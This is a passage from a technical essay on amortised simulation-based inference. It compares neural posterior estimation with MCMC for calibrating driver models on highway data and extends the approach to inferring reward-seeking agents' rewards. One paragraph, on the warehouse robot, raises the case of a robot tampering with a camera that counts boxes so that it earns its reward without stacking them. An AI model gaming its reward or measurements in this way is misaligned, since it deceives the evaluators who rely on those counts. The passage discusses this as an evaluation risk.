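Papamakarios and Murray correct the network's output after training by multiplying it by p(θ)/p̃(θ) and rescaling it to a total probability of 1. In the example, this subtracts the proposal's precision and adds the prior's, giving 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which restores the variance of 0.5. It also restores the mean of 1. The method needs a simple proposal, such as a single normal distribution, and can break down if the network is inaccurate. If the network had returned a variance of 0.4, the corrected precision would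 be 2.5 − 4 + 1 = −0.5, but no distribution has a negative precision. Papamakarios and Murray found that this rarely happened, and took it as a sign of a badly chosen set-up when it did.

Another option is to weight each training pair by p(θ)/p̃(θ), so that the weighted pairs look like draws from the prior. In the example, a pair with θ = −0.5 would get 131 times the weight of a pair with θ = 1, so a few rare simulations would dominate training. Greenberg and colleagues report that such weights can make learning slow or inaccurate.

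Automatic posterior transformation applies the correction during training. The network's output q represents the true posterior. Before computing the loss, the program multiplies q by p̃(θ)/p(θ), normalizes the product, and compares the result with the simulated parameters. In the example, N(1, 0.5) becomes N(1.2, 0.2), which matches the simulations, so training produces the right q without a later correction.

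Rescaling requires an integral that usually has no formula when q is a flow. Greenberg and colleagues avoid the integral by training the network to identify which of a few candidate parameter sets produced the trajectory. The probability it assigns to each candidate is q(θ | x)/p(θ), divided by the sum of that ratio over all the candidates. For x = 2 and the candidates 0 and 1, the correct posterior gives candidate 1 a probability of 82%. If the network assigns the correct probabilities for every such choice, q must have the same shape as the true posterior. When the prior has hard limits, however, q may put some probability outside them, and the user has to discard the draws that fall there.

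Proposals could also help with rare but important rewards. If an evaluator gives a dangerous reward a prior probability of one in a thousand, 10,000 simulations from the prior would include only about ten examples of it. Simulating the dangerous and harmless rewards equally often would teach the network much more about how they differ. But without a correction, the network would assign a 50% probability to the dangerous reward after an episode that gave no evidence about which reward the agent has. Multiplying each reward's probability by the ratio of its prior probability to its proposal probability brings the dangerous reward back to one in a thousand.

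Papamakarios and Murray found that a network trained using a proposal built around one recording was accurate only near that recording, so training in rounds gives up most of the benefit of amortisation. That approach suits a single important case, but a network for thousands of drivers has to train on the whole prior.

### When training pays for itself

Amortisation saves time once the number of trajectories exceeds

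(simulation time + training time) / (MCMC time per trajectory − network time per trajectory)

Suppose simulation and training take two hours and the network then takes a tenth of a second per trajectory. Abodo and colleagues' calibration took about 4.4 seconds per driver, so the network saves time overall only after about 1,700 drivers. If a model with correlated errors takes a minute per driver, the network saves time after about 120 drivers, and if it takes an hour, the network saves time from the third driver onward.

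When inferring rewards, planning is likely to take most of the time. Each simulated episode requires planning once, as does each step of a basic MCMC run. The planning time then cancels out, so the break-even point is the number of training simulations divided by the number of MCMC steps per episode. With 500,000 simulations and 10,000 steps, the break-even point is 50 episodes.

This calculation leaves out the compute needed to check the method. A standard test compares posteriors with known parameters in hundreds or thousands of simulated cases, which *GenSBI* says takes a prohibitive amount of compute for methods that start afresh with each case. An engineer whose break-even point is 120 drivers would exceed it by running 300 test cases, before analyzing any real driver.

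### How many simulations are enough

Few studies vary the simulation budget for a model of moving agents. Huang and Radev (2025) varied it in *Modeling Multi-Agent Motion Dynamics in Immersive Rooms*, which simulates people in a room whose walls display a moving virtual world. Each of the 49 people moves partly towards the nearest landmark and partly with their neighbours. The unknown parameters are the balance between these two influences, the radius within which people notice their neighbours, their speed and the noise in their heading. A transformer encodes a minute of movement, and a flow-matching network returns the posterior.

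The system was trained on 3,000, 30,000 and 480,000 simulations and tested on 300 new ones. Calibration error is the average gap between how often credible intervals should contain the true value and how often they do. Relative error measures how far posterior draws are from the true value, scaled so that draws from the prior score 1. Contraction is the share of the prior variance that the data remove.

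| Parameter | Calibration error (3,000 / 30,000 / 480,000) | Relative error | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of influences | 0.149 / 0.078 / 0.015 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.31 | 0.87 / 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Sensing radius | 0.120 / 0.076 / 0.040 | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.50 |
| Speed | 0.170 / 0.071 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Heading noise | 0.177 / 0.121 / 0.011 | 0.52 / 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.92 / 0.82 |

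Calibration improved with every increase in the budget, but the relative error was lowest at 30,000. This may be partly because overconfident posteriors score better on this error measure. In the small example, the expected squared error is 1.0 for a draw from the correct posterior and 0.75 for a draw from one with half the variance. Huang and Radev found that the intervals from the two smaller budgets contained the true value too rarely, so some of the narrowness of those posteriors was unwarranted. The effect was clearest for the sensing radius, whose apparent contraction fell from 0.84 to 0.50 once the network was well calibrated.

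The table does not isolate the effect of the simulation budget, because the networks also made different numbers of updates. The networks with the two smaller budgets trained on each simulation 100 times, while the network with the largest budget trained on each simulation once. The 30,000-simulation network therefore made about six times as many updates as the 480,000-simulation one.

More simulations improve the network but don't add information to a trajectory. In an extension, Huang and Radev made some landmarks more eye-catching than others and tried to infer how strongly people prefer an eye-catching landmark to a nearby one. The calibration error was only 0.010, but the contraction was 0.105, so the network's posterior was close to the prior. Their simulated people have no rewards, but this parameter is the most like a preference, and a minute of movement contained very little information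 about it.

### Comparisons with other methods

Where a reference posterior exists, amortised networks tend to come fairly close to it. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) trained networks that take both the data and a setting for how heavily to weight it, so a single network can handle different settings. On standard benchmarks, their posteriors were broadly comparable to those of methods that start over for each setting.

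Other work tries to reduce the number of simulations. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, studied a simulated market whose traders switch between forecasting rules. They trained one flow to imitate the simulator's encoded output, then used that flow to generate extra training pairs for a second flow, which estimated the posterior. With 1,000 real simulations and 9,000 imitations, the posteriors were on average closer to an MCMC reference than those from 10,000 real simulations. The average time per fit fell from 65 minutes to 10 in one version of the market and from 68 to 16 in the other.

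The imitations may not account for all of the improvement, because the two methods also trained their encoders differently. When the researchers held the encoder fixed, adding imitations improved nine of ten fits in one version of the market and worsened eight of ten in the other. They also trained in rounds on a single simulated observation per version, so each time is for one posterior and does not measure amortised inference.

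The closest parallel to inferring a driver or a reward from one trajectory is Oberhofer and colleagues' work on the electricity grid. Their network, trained on 500,000 simulations, takes a single 15-minute recording of grid frequency and returns a posterior over the strength of the grid's control mechanisms, the imbalance between supply and demand, and the noise. On 1,000 real recordings from 2025, from continental Europe and the Nordic countries, simulations from these posteriors matched the data better than least squares, recordings from the same time of day a year earlier, and a method that keeps only the simulations most similar to the data. The posteriors were also well calibrated on simulated recordings. But the study did not run MCMC on the real recordings, and a posterior can reproduce those well and still be too narrow or too wide.

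## Testing the network against Bayesian calibration on highway data

MCMC can compute the posterior for the IDM, so car-following is a good test of whether a network returns the right posterior. Kong and colleagues trained networks to infer driver parameters and compared them with Bayesian calibration on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. Their system, Active Simulation-Based Calibration (ASBC), predicted ten-second stretches of driving much better than the Bayesian baselines. But because the baselines modeled one average driver and the network modeled each driver individually, the comparison doesn't show how close the network came to the posterior that MCMC would have given for the same driver.

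### From fifteen seconds of driving to a posterior

ASBC simulates an IDM driver with a random error in the acceleration at each time step. In ASBC-Gaussian, the errors are independent. In ASBC-Matérn, they come from a Gaussian process whose correlation falls to about half after one length scale and almost to zero after three. Both networks infer the five IDM parameters and the size of the errors, and the ASBC-Matérn network also infers the length scale.

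The priors are wide and centre on the recommended IDM values, but the program rejects any draw outside these ranges:

| Parameter | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Desired speed | 20–40 m/s |
| Jam distance | 1–6 m |
| Time headway | 0.6–4.5 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.2–3.5 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 0.4–4.0 m/s² |

The encoder is a small transformer network. It processes each of the 75 readings together with its close neighbours, while a separate summary vector draws on the whole fifteen seconds. The encoder outputs 64 numbers, which a masked autoregressive flow turns into a posterior. A final transformation keeps every parameter positive.

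Training goes like this:

1. Draw 4,000 parameter sets from the prior. Pair each with fifteen seconds of a real leader's motion, simulate the follower, and train the network on the results.
2. Draw up to 5,000 new candidate parameter sets, pair them with leader motions, and simulate the 2,000 pairs that score highest on a measure of usefulness.
3. Put the new simulations into a buffer that holds only the latest 4,000, and train on the buffer.
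4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to ten rounds. Stop early if the network no longer improves on a fixed set of held-out simulations.

A full run therefore uses at most 24,000 simulations.

### Choosing which simulations to run

The measure of usefulness adapts an idea from Griesemer, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference*. They reasoned that a network learns most from simulations where its estimates are uncertain. They find these places with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the density for a candidate θ changes a lot from one random version of the network to another, the estimate of θ's plausibility is uncertain.

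ASBC evaluates 20 random versions and scores each candidate as

α(θ) = average of log q(θ | x) + log of the variance of log q(θ | x)

Suppose one candidate has an average log density of −2 and a variance of 0.5, and another has an average of −5 and a variance of 4. Their scores are −2.7 and −3.6. The network's estimate is more uncertain for the second candidate, but that candidate is too implausible to simulate first.

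The evidence that such choices help is modest. Griesemer and colleagues estimated 5,329 traffic flows between parts of Munich from simulated counts at 507 detectors, using only 128 simulations per run. Averaged over five runs, the same kind of network did better with active choice than without it in all eight scenarios, though the gain was often smaller than the variation between runs. An established optimisation method did slightly better in two of the eight.

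They also ran three benchmarks with known posteriors, using 1,024 simulations each, and measured how accurately a classifier could tell the network's samples from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance. Active choice lowered the accuracy from 0.749 to 0.725 on one benchmark, from 0.987 to 0.985 on another and from 0.773 to 0.771 on the last, so all three posteriors were still easy to tell from the correct ones.

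Deistler and colleagues recommend active methods for inference about one specific observation, and Griesemer and colleagues use their own active method that way. ASBC needs a single network for all drivers, so it averages α(θ) over a sample of real recordings. It draws its candidates from a mixture of the prior and the network's current posteriors for real drivers. In the first round, 90% of the candidates come from the prior, and that share falls by ten percentage points in each later round.

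ASBC also chooses the leader's motion, which is its main addition. It starts from real leaders and gradually mixes in altered copies, with slightly different speeds or timing. Each leader motion gets a score ρ(L) that is higher the more closely it resembles its five nearest neighbours, judged by summary statistics of speed and acceleration. The program then picks pairs one at a time, maximising

α(θ) × ρ(L) − a penalty for resembling pairs it has already picked

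This formula does not measure whether a particular leader would reveal a particular parameter. A leader at constant speed may be typical of the data and still give no information about comfortable braking. A leader who brakes hard would reveal much more, but rare motions have few close neighbours and so get a low ρ. The penalty for similarity only partly offsets this.

*Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (Sürer, 2026) ties the choice of simulations more directly to the posterior. Sürer's method fits a statistical approximation to the simulator and picks the parameters and experimental conditions that should most reduce uncertainty about the posterior density. It can also repeat an earlier simulation when random noise is the bigger problem. Both methods choose simulations, whereas *ASBI* (2025) uses "active" to mean choosing informative actions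 in the real environment.

### Ten-second predictions

Kong and colleagues kept only HighD recordings in which a car followed the same leader for at least 40 seconds. They trained and tested on different followers. For each test driver, the network took one fifteen-second window and returned a posterior, from which they drew 500 parameter sets. They then simulated ten-second stretches of that driver's recording, starting every four seconds. Each simulation started from the recorded gap and speed and used the leader's recorded motion.

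The gap error is the root-mean-square difference between the real gap and the average of the simulated ones. Because it ignores how widely the simulations spread, Kong and colleagues also report the energy score:

energy score = average distance from a simulation to the real recording − half the average distance between two simulations

Suppose the real gap is 30 metres. A forecast of exactly 32 metres scores 2. A forecast split evenly between 28 and 32 is also off by 2 metres every time, but two independent draws from it differ by 2 metres on average. Subtracting half that difference gives a score of 2 − 1 = 1. A forecast split evenly between 20 and 40 has the same average but scores 10 − 5 = 5. Lower scores are better, so the score rewards including uncertainty in a forecast but not exaggerating it.

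In the actual tests, the distance runs over all 50 readings in a stretch, which makes the numbers larger:

| Method | Gap error (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Energy score, gap | Energy score, speed | Energy score, acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASBC-Gaussian | 2.63 | 0.63 | 15.5 | 3.57 | 1.59 |
| ASBC-Matérn | 2.46 | 0.63 | 13.5 | 3.37 | 1.51 |
| Pooled, correlated errors | 3.38 | 1.09 | 24.6 | 6.34 | 2.38 |
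| Pooled, independent errors | 3.96 | 1.04 | 26.7 | 7.03 | 2.74 |

The baselines are the pooled versions of the memory-augmented IDM and the Bayesian IDM, fitted with Zhang and Sun's published code. ASBC beats both on every measure, by a wider margin on the energy score than on the gap error.

Comparing the two gap columns shows how much each method's spread lowers its energy score. A forecast that consisted only of its own average path would have an energy score of √50, or 7.07, times its gap error. If both columns average over the same stretches in the same way, this gives 18.6 for ASBC-Gaussian and 17.4 for ASBC-Matérn, so their spread lowers the score by 17% and 23%, respectively. The same calculation gives 23.9 and 28.0 for the pooled baselines, close to their actual scores, so their spread has almost no effect. This is probably because a pooled forecast scatters around the average driver,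 and a driver who always follows more closely than average stays to one side of that average.

The difference between the two ASBC variants is less certain. Their average gap errors differ by 0.18 metres, while the standard deviation between training runs is 0.15 metres for the Gaussian variant and 0.21 for the Matérn one. Kong and colleagues also plot errors for individual stretches, where the medians are much further apart, at 3.19 and 1.75 metres. A few very bad stretches should pull the average above the median, but the Gaussian variant's average in the table is below its median in the plot. The plot and the table must therefore summarise different runs or average the errors differently. The table is safer to rely on because it covers five training runs per variant.

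### What the design choices contribute

Kong and colleagues retrained the system without parts of the active selection. One version drew all its parameters from the prior, and another chose parameters actively but paired them with random leaders. The full system's energy scores were lower than those of these versions, by 26.5 to 41% with correlated errors and by 4.6 to 17.5% with independent errors.

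Applying those percentages to the gap scores in the table gives between 18 and 23 for the reduced Matérn versions and between 16 and 19 for the reduced Gaussian versions. All of these still beat the pooled baselines, but without the full selection, correlated errors may give no advantage over independent ones. Kong and colleagues explain that correlated errors can absorb a persistent mismatch, so well-chosen leader motions are needed to separate the driver's behavior from the errors.

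When training continued past the round where early stopping would have ended it, the Gaussian variant's errors on real drivers rose, while the Matérn variant's stayed fairly stable. Kong and colleagues suggest that the selected simulations had become too concentrated and no longer resembled the driving in the test.

They also varied the length of the input for the Gaussian variant. Predictions improved sharply as the input grew from very short histories, then levelled off before fifteen seconds. Results also depended more on the random seed when the input was very short. Longer recordings may add little because they mostly contain more steady driving, so the plateau does not show that fifteen seconds are enough to determine the driver's parameters. Kong and colleagues propose letting the network pick out informative moments, such as braking.

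### Driver pair 426

Car pair 426 in HighD is the one for which independent and correlated errors implied different driver parameters. Both variants followed the main trends in the real gap, speed and acceleration over ten seconds, but their 95% prediction intervals differed. The limits jumped from one reading to the next with independent errors, especially for acceleration, but widened smoothly with correlated errors during long manoeuvres such as sustained braking.

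Correlated errors can also change the average prediction without any change in the driver's parameters. Suppose a driver is accelerating 0.2 m/s² harder than the IDM predicts, and the length scale is three seconds. The correlated model predicts that the difference will shrink to about 0.18 m/s² after one second and 0.10 after three. The independent model predicts no remaining difference, so it can only fit a lasting one by changing the driver's parameters. This is why the same fifteen seconds implied weak braking under one assumption and stronger braking under the other.

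Good predictions cannot show which description is right. Either may be adequate for an engineer who wants to simulate the next ten seconds, but they give conflicting answers about how hard this driver is willing to brake. Neither network's posterior includes the uncertainty about which kind of error to assume.

### How much comes from fitting drivers individually

Kong and colleagues used pooled baselines because running MCMC separately for every driver would take too much computation. But Zhang and Sun's MCMC results for their two test vehicles show how much individual fitting can achieve without a network:

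| Individual fit compared with pooled fit | Reduction in gap error | Speed error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASBC, independent errors | 33% | 40% | 34% |
| ASBC, correlated errors | 27% | 42% | 24% |
| MCMC, car 273, independent errors | 24% | 46% | 44% |
| MCMC, car 273, correlated errors | 7% | 49% | 52% |
| MCMC, truck 211, independent errors | 19% | 40% | 30% |
| MCMC, truck 211, correlated errors | 10% | 40% | 48% |

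Individual MCMC improved on pooling by about as much as ASBC did for speed, and usually by more for acceleration. ASBC reduced gap error more, but its simulations lasted ten seconds, while Zhang and Sun's lasted only three, leaving less time for differences in speed to build up into differences in gap. The MCMC figures also cover only two vehicles, both in the calibration data. Still, fitting each driver separately could plausibly account for most of ASBC's advantage.

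The network may also have had an advantage because its input included part of what it had to predict. Kong and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the fifteen-second input from the scoring. A 40-second recording contains eight ten-second stretches starting four seconds apart, and at least four of them overlap with the input window wherever it lies. If those stretches counted, much of the score measures how well the network describes driving that was already in its input.

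The methods also had different priors. Zhang and Sun's published pooled fits have average desired speeds of 12 to 15 m/s, but ASBC's prior excludes anything below 20 m/s. This difference matters in slow traffic, and a car that takes 40 seconds to cross the 420 metres in view averages at most 10.5 m/s. At 10 m/s, a desired speed of 12 m/s reduces the IDM's free acceleration by 48%, compared with 6% for a desired speed of 20 m/s.

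Incomplete comparisons are common in this field. Hickert and colleagues reviewed new calibration methods for traffic simulators and found only one paper that compared its method with two or more earlier ones. Kong and colleagues do report their parameter ranges, without which readers could not see the difference in priors.

### Which posterior does the network learn?

ASBC trains on the simulations it selects without correcting for the selection, whereas Griesemer and colleagues keep all their simulations and correct the result back to the prior. Each round of ASBC replaces 2,000 of the 4,000 simulations in its buffer, so no warm-up draws remain after two rounds. From then on, the network learns the posterior that would be correct if the selected simulations had been drawn from the prior. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and consider it appropriate because the selection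 concentrates on drivers like those in the data.

With only one recording, repeating this process would count the same evidence many times. Repeating it with many drivers is less harmful. Suppose a trait varies across drivers with a true variance of 1, each recording measures it with a noise variance of 1, and the stated prior has the right mean but a variance of 4. If each round used the average of all drivers' posteriors as the new prior, the prior's variance would fall from 4 to 2.08, then 1.59, then 1.37, and approach the true value of 1. For a driver whose measured trait is 2 above the mean, the posterior relative to that mean is N(1.6, 0.8) under the stated prior and N(1, 0.5) under the learned prior with variance 1.

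The second answer resembles hierarchical calibration, which also pulls individuals towards the population, and it may well predict better. This pull could explain part of the benefit that Kong and colleagues attribute to choosing informative simulations, since the version that drew only from the prior lacked it. ASBC is more complicated than this example because it keeps some draws from the stated prior and then selects for uncertainty and typical leaders, so nobody can write down the prior its posteriors are based on.

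The results also do not show whether the posteriors are too narrow. Kong and colleagues list uncertainty calibration among their contributions, but they report no coverage test, which would check whether 90% credible intervals contain the true parameters 90% of the time. The energy score tests the spread of predicted motion, and a parameter such as desired speed can be badly wrong without affecting the motion much. Overconfidence is a real risk, because Huang and Radev's networks were still overconfident after 30,000 simulations. A coverage test would have taken little extra work, because the held-out simulations used for early stopping have known parameters, and the test only required counting how often the intervals contained them.

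### A fair test

A direct comparison would give MCMC and the network the same model, prior and recording. For ASBC's simulator, MCMC can use an exact likelihood, and fifteen seconds are short enough that even the correlated version needs only a 74-by-74 matrix. The test could run as follows:

1. Train one network on draws from the stated prior, and another with active selection and a correction back to that prior.
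2. Simulate a few hundred drivers with known parameters, and check the coverage of both networks and of MCMC.
3. Pick about 100 real test drivers at random, and run several long MCMC chains on the same fifteen seconds that the networks read. Real gaps and speeds do not fit the simulator's update rule exactly, so all the methods need the same allowance for measurement error.
4. Compare the posteriors' averages, widths and correlations for each driver, and see whether a classifier can tell the networks' samples from those of MCMC.
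5. Predict only driving that comes after the fifteen seconds, with the networks, individual MCMC and pooled MCMC.

Even at ten minutes per driver, step 3 would take less than 17 hours on one machine. In step 5, comparing pooled with individual MCMC would show how much fitting drivers separately helps, and comparing individual MCMC with a network would show how much accuracy amortisation loses. The comparison should also include ASBC as published. A perfect network could only match individual MCMC, because both would return the same posterior. If ASBC predicted real drivers clearly better than individual MCMC, the improvement would have to come from something other than accurate inference, such as the population of drivers that its selection has built into the prior.

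## Replacing the driver with a reward-seeking agent

The IDM computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's parameters with a single formula. No such formula converts a reward into actions, so a simulator of reward-seeking agents needs a planner to compute a policy before the agent takes its first step. This extra stage barely changes the logic of NPE, but it can increase simulation time from milliseconds to days.

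### Simulating agents with known rewards

A reward function has a separate value for every action in every state, which is usually far too many numbers to infer from one episode. An evaluator can reduce them to a few weights on features:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Each feature φ measures something that might affect the reward, such as the time a step takes or the number of boxes it moves. The weights w take the place of the driver's parameters, and the procedure becomes:

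1. Draw a set of weights w from the prior.
2. Solve the planning problem for w, which gives a policy π_w.
3. Let a simulated agent follow π_w for one episode x, and store the pair (w, x).
4. Repeat these steps many times, then train an encoder and a flow to maximise the average of log q(w | x).

Take a delivery robot that can cross a flowerbed in two steps or go round it in four. Each step costs 1, and crossing the flowerbed costs an extra penalty w, which is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. The robot is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1. An evaluator simulates 1,000 robots with each penalty:

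| Penalty w | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Robots that go round | Share of all robots that go round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | 119 | 8% |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 500 | 33% |
| 4 | −6 | −4 | 881 | 59% |

If a real robot goes round the flowerbed, the last column is the posterior over its penalty. A network trained on the 3,000 pairs would learn these shares from the examples alone, as it would for drivers.

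### The likelihood of an episode

In this example the evaluator could also have used Bayes' theorem directly, because the probability of each route is known. The same is possible for longer episodes if every state and action is on record. The probability of an episode is

p(x | w) = p(s₀) × Π π_w(a_t | s_t) × p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), with the product running over all time steps t

The starting state and the transitions do not depend on the reward, so they cancel out of the posterior:

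p(w | x) ∝ p(w) × Π π_w(a_t | s_t)

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, each action adds this much to the log-likelihood:

log π_w(a_t | s_t) = Q_w(s_t, a_t)/τ − log Σ exp(Q_w(s_t, b)/τ), with the sum running over all available actions b

An action is therefore evidence for a reward only to the extent that its advantage over the alternatives is larger under that reward than under others. If a corridor has only one sensible direction, walking down it for a hundred steps has nearly the same probability under every candidate reward, so the posterior hardly changes. A long episode can contain very little evidence, just as a long recording of steady driving can.

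A related formula scores whole trajectories instead of single actions. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, use it for agents that each try to reach a goal g:

p(x | g) = (1/Z_g) × p(s₀) × Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) × exp(Σ r_g(s_t, a_t))

If there is no discounting and the outcome of every action is deterministic, this expression gives the same probabilities as a sequence of Boltzmann choices at τ = 1, provided that Q includes the agent's preference for varying its actions. The partition function Z_g is the sum of the rest of the expression over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is large for goals that are easy to reach.

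Leaving out the normalising constant Z can badly distort the inference. Suppose a building has 100 possible paths, of which 50 pass through the hallway and two reach the storeroom. A robot gets a reward of 3 for reaching its goal, and it takes a path through the hallway to the storeroom. The path scores exp(3) = 20.09 under either goal, so without Z and with equal priors, the two goals would look equally likely. But Z is 50 × 20.09 + 50 = 1,054 for the hallway and 2 × 20.09 + 98 = 138 for the storeroom. The likelihoods are therefore 0.019 and 0.145, which give the storeroom a posterior probability of 88%. The storeroom is more probable because a robot with the hallway as its goal could have taken any of 49 other paths for the same reward. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an existing imitation method without this term can mistake one reward-maximising policy for another.

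### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. They combined a Boltzmann-style likelihood with a prior over rewards and sampled the posterior by MCMC. Their method is the counterpart of per-driver Bayesian calibration, except that the sampler has to solve a planning problem at every step before it can compute the likelihood. Even if the recorded episode visits only a few states, the plan has to cover every state the agent might have reached from them.

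Sampling is unnecessary when there are only a few candidate reward parameters. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, a 2020 paper on demonstrators who are still learning their task, uses a finite set of them, so p(x) is a sum over that set.

Some likelihoods are hard to calculate even with a perfect planner. *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* (Moon, Do and colleagues, 2022) aims to infer what people are trading off when they click on a moving target with a mouse. In its model, the state includes where the person thinks the target is, and the action includes how far ahead the person plans the movement. A recording of the cursor contains neither, so the likelihood is hard to calculate even though the user is easy to simulate, as with the wind on the thrown ball. An evaluator who can log a software agent's actions but not its memory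 or its beliefs about the task has the same problem.

### One policy for every reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, published in 2017, already inferred rewards by simulation. For each candidate reward, the method trains a policy, simulates its behaviour and measures the distance between summaries of the simulated and real behaviour. It fits a statistical model to these distances, uses the model to choose the next candidate, and eventually derives an approximate posterior from it. In a small test problem, the method recovered the reward parameters about as well as inference with an exact likelihood, and considerably faster.

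Training a policy for every candidate is the slow step. Moon and colleagues report that it took six hours per candidate in earlier work on people searching a menu, and that a single policy for their own mouse task took about two days. A search might need only a hundred candidates, but NPE needs many thousands. A later study of menu search used 262,000 parameter sets, and training a policy for each at six hours apiece would take about 180 years.

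Their remedy is a reward-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the reward weights as an extra input. It works like this:

1. At the start of each training episode, draw new reward weights.
2. For each of 50 possible actions, have the network predict four future totals: successful clicks, failed clicks, effort and time.
3. Multiply the four totals by the reward weights and add them up, which gives Q for each action. Take the action with the highest Q, apart from occasional exploration.
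4. Update the network so that its predictions agree better with what happened.

The weights must be an input as well as a multiplier because the future totals depend on the agent's later behavior, which depends on its reward. Training the shared policy took four to five days, about as long as training two or three separate policies, but it covers the whole range of weights. At seven settings for which the researchers also trained separate policies, the shared policy accounted for 91% of the variation in the separate policies' success rates and 93% of the variation in their completion times.

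With this policy in place, inferring the reward weights from 2,400 real clicks took about four hours. The researchers fixed the penalty for a missed click at −1, since only the ratios between weights affect which action is best. They then compared people who had instructions to be accurate, to be fast, or to be both:

| Instruction | Successful click | Effort | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.08 | −4.46 | −3.19 |
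| Both equally | 3.10 | −4.19 | −11.82 |
| Speed | 2.50 | −2.64 | −12.00 |

The changes make sense, since people in a hurry put less weight on hitting the target and more on saving time. But nobody knows the true weights, so plausibility is the only check. Two of the values for speed, 2.50 and −12.00, are exactly at the limits of the allowed range, so the data might have favoured more extreme ones. Each row is the peak of a posterior for the pooled data of 20 people, so it describes an average participant.

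A shared policy can also cause errors that matter for safety if it misses a strategy during training. The warehouse robot's reward, for example, might depend on boxes on the shelf or on boxes that a camera counts. If the policy never discovers that a robot can tamper with the camera, simulated robots with the camera reward will stack boxes like all the others. A network trained on those episodes would learn that the two rewards lead to the same behavior. Its output would be unreliable if the real robot did tamper with the camera, because its training data would contain no examples of tampering. The evaluator can reduce this risk by training separate policies for the most worrying rewards, with extra exploration, and checking that the shared policy finds the same strategies.

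### Amortising the decision

Once a network can replace the planner, MCMC becomes fast too. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) applies this approach to simple human tasks such as throwing a ball at a target. The simulated person gets a noisy impression of the target's distance, combines it with prior expectations, and picks the throw with the lowest expected cost, which can include effort as well as missing the target. The throw itself is also slightly random.

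A network learns to choose the best throw for any combination of noise, expectations and costs. It needs no solved examples, because the training loss is the simulated person's expected cost. Training took ten minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can then use the network inside the likelihood, and it drew 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials in ten seconds. Where an exact solution exists, the network's posteriors closely matched those obtained with that solution.

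The method also made it practical to study when a person's prior beliefs can be confused with their costs. Suppose a target is 10 metres away and someone throws the ball 9 metres on average. They might expect targets at around 5 metres and give that expectation a weight of 20%, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Or they might judge the distance correctly but throw 10% short to save effort. No number of throws at this one target can distinguish the two explanations. Throws at a target 5 metres away can, because the first person would throw 5 metres on average and the second 4.5.

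A network trained to infer only an AI agent's reward will attribute all of the agent's behaviour to that reward, including behaviour that comes from a mistaken belief. An evaluator who thinks the agent might hold mistaken beliefs has to draw beliefs as well as rewards from a prior, and accept a wider posterior over rewards.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, a 2020 paper, extends the idea to agents that act over many steps and see only part of their environment. Its neural networks approximate the best policy for a family of tasks, and a search then finds the simulated agent that best explains the observed behaviour. The search returns only one agent, so obtaining a range of plausible agents would take an additional sampling step.

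*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces AVRIL, which amortises inference over states and actions. One network returns a distribution over the reward for any state and action, and another estimates the agent's Q-function. This gives the uncertainty in the reward at each state without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. But both networks are trained on the recorded behaviour of a single agent, so an evaluator must retrain them for each new agent.

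### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) amortises reward inference across tasks. The method starts from tasks with known rewards and recorded behaviour. A transformer compresses the behaviour into a task summary, and a second network uses that summary to predict the reward in any given state. Because the evaluator can query one state after another, the reward does not have to be expressed as a short list of weights. The researchers consider this important because people's rewards in complex environments are unlikely to have a known formula.

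Training minimises the squared error between predicted and actual rewards. For a given episode, the average squared error of a prediction c is

E[(c − R)² | x] = Var(R | x) + (c − E[R | x])²

The network cannot affect the variance, so the best prediction is the posterior mean. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method converges to this mean as the training data grow. The proof assumes that the network is sufficiently flexible and reaches the lowest possible loss, that the labelled states come from everywhere in the environment, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

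For the robot that went round the flowerbed, the posterior mean is a penalty of 3, which is not one of the three possible values. It is still the right number for some purposes. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest average return over the posterior. A second robot trying to maximize the first one's reward can therefore use a penalty of 3 and take the detour.

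Predicting the first robot's behaviour is different, because its choices are not linear in its reward. Suppose it reaches another flowerbed, where the detour takes only three steps. With the posterior mean penalty of 3, it would cross the flowerbed 12% of the time. Averaging over the full posterior gives 18%, and a third of that comes from the 8% chance that the penalty is zero, which the mean alone doesn't show.

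Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The training data covered 1,280 tasks with random goals, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 randomly chosen states labelled with their rewards. After inferring the reward for a new task, they trained an arm to maximise it and measured the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the arm covered.

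In one test, the arm had to learn to pick up an object and place it at the goal, but the demonstrations only showed an arm reaching towards the goal without touching the object. The trained arms scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for arms trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. These methods learn from the demonstrations for one task at a time, so they could not learn that the reach showed where to place the object.

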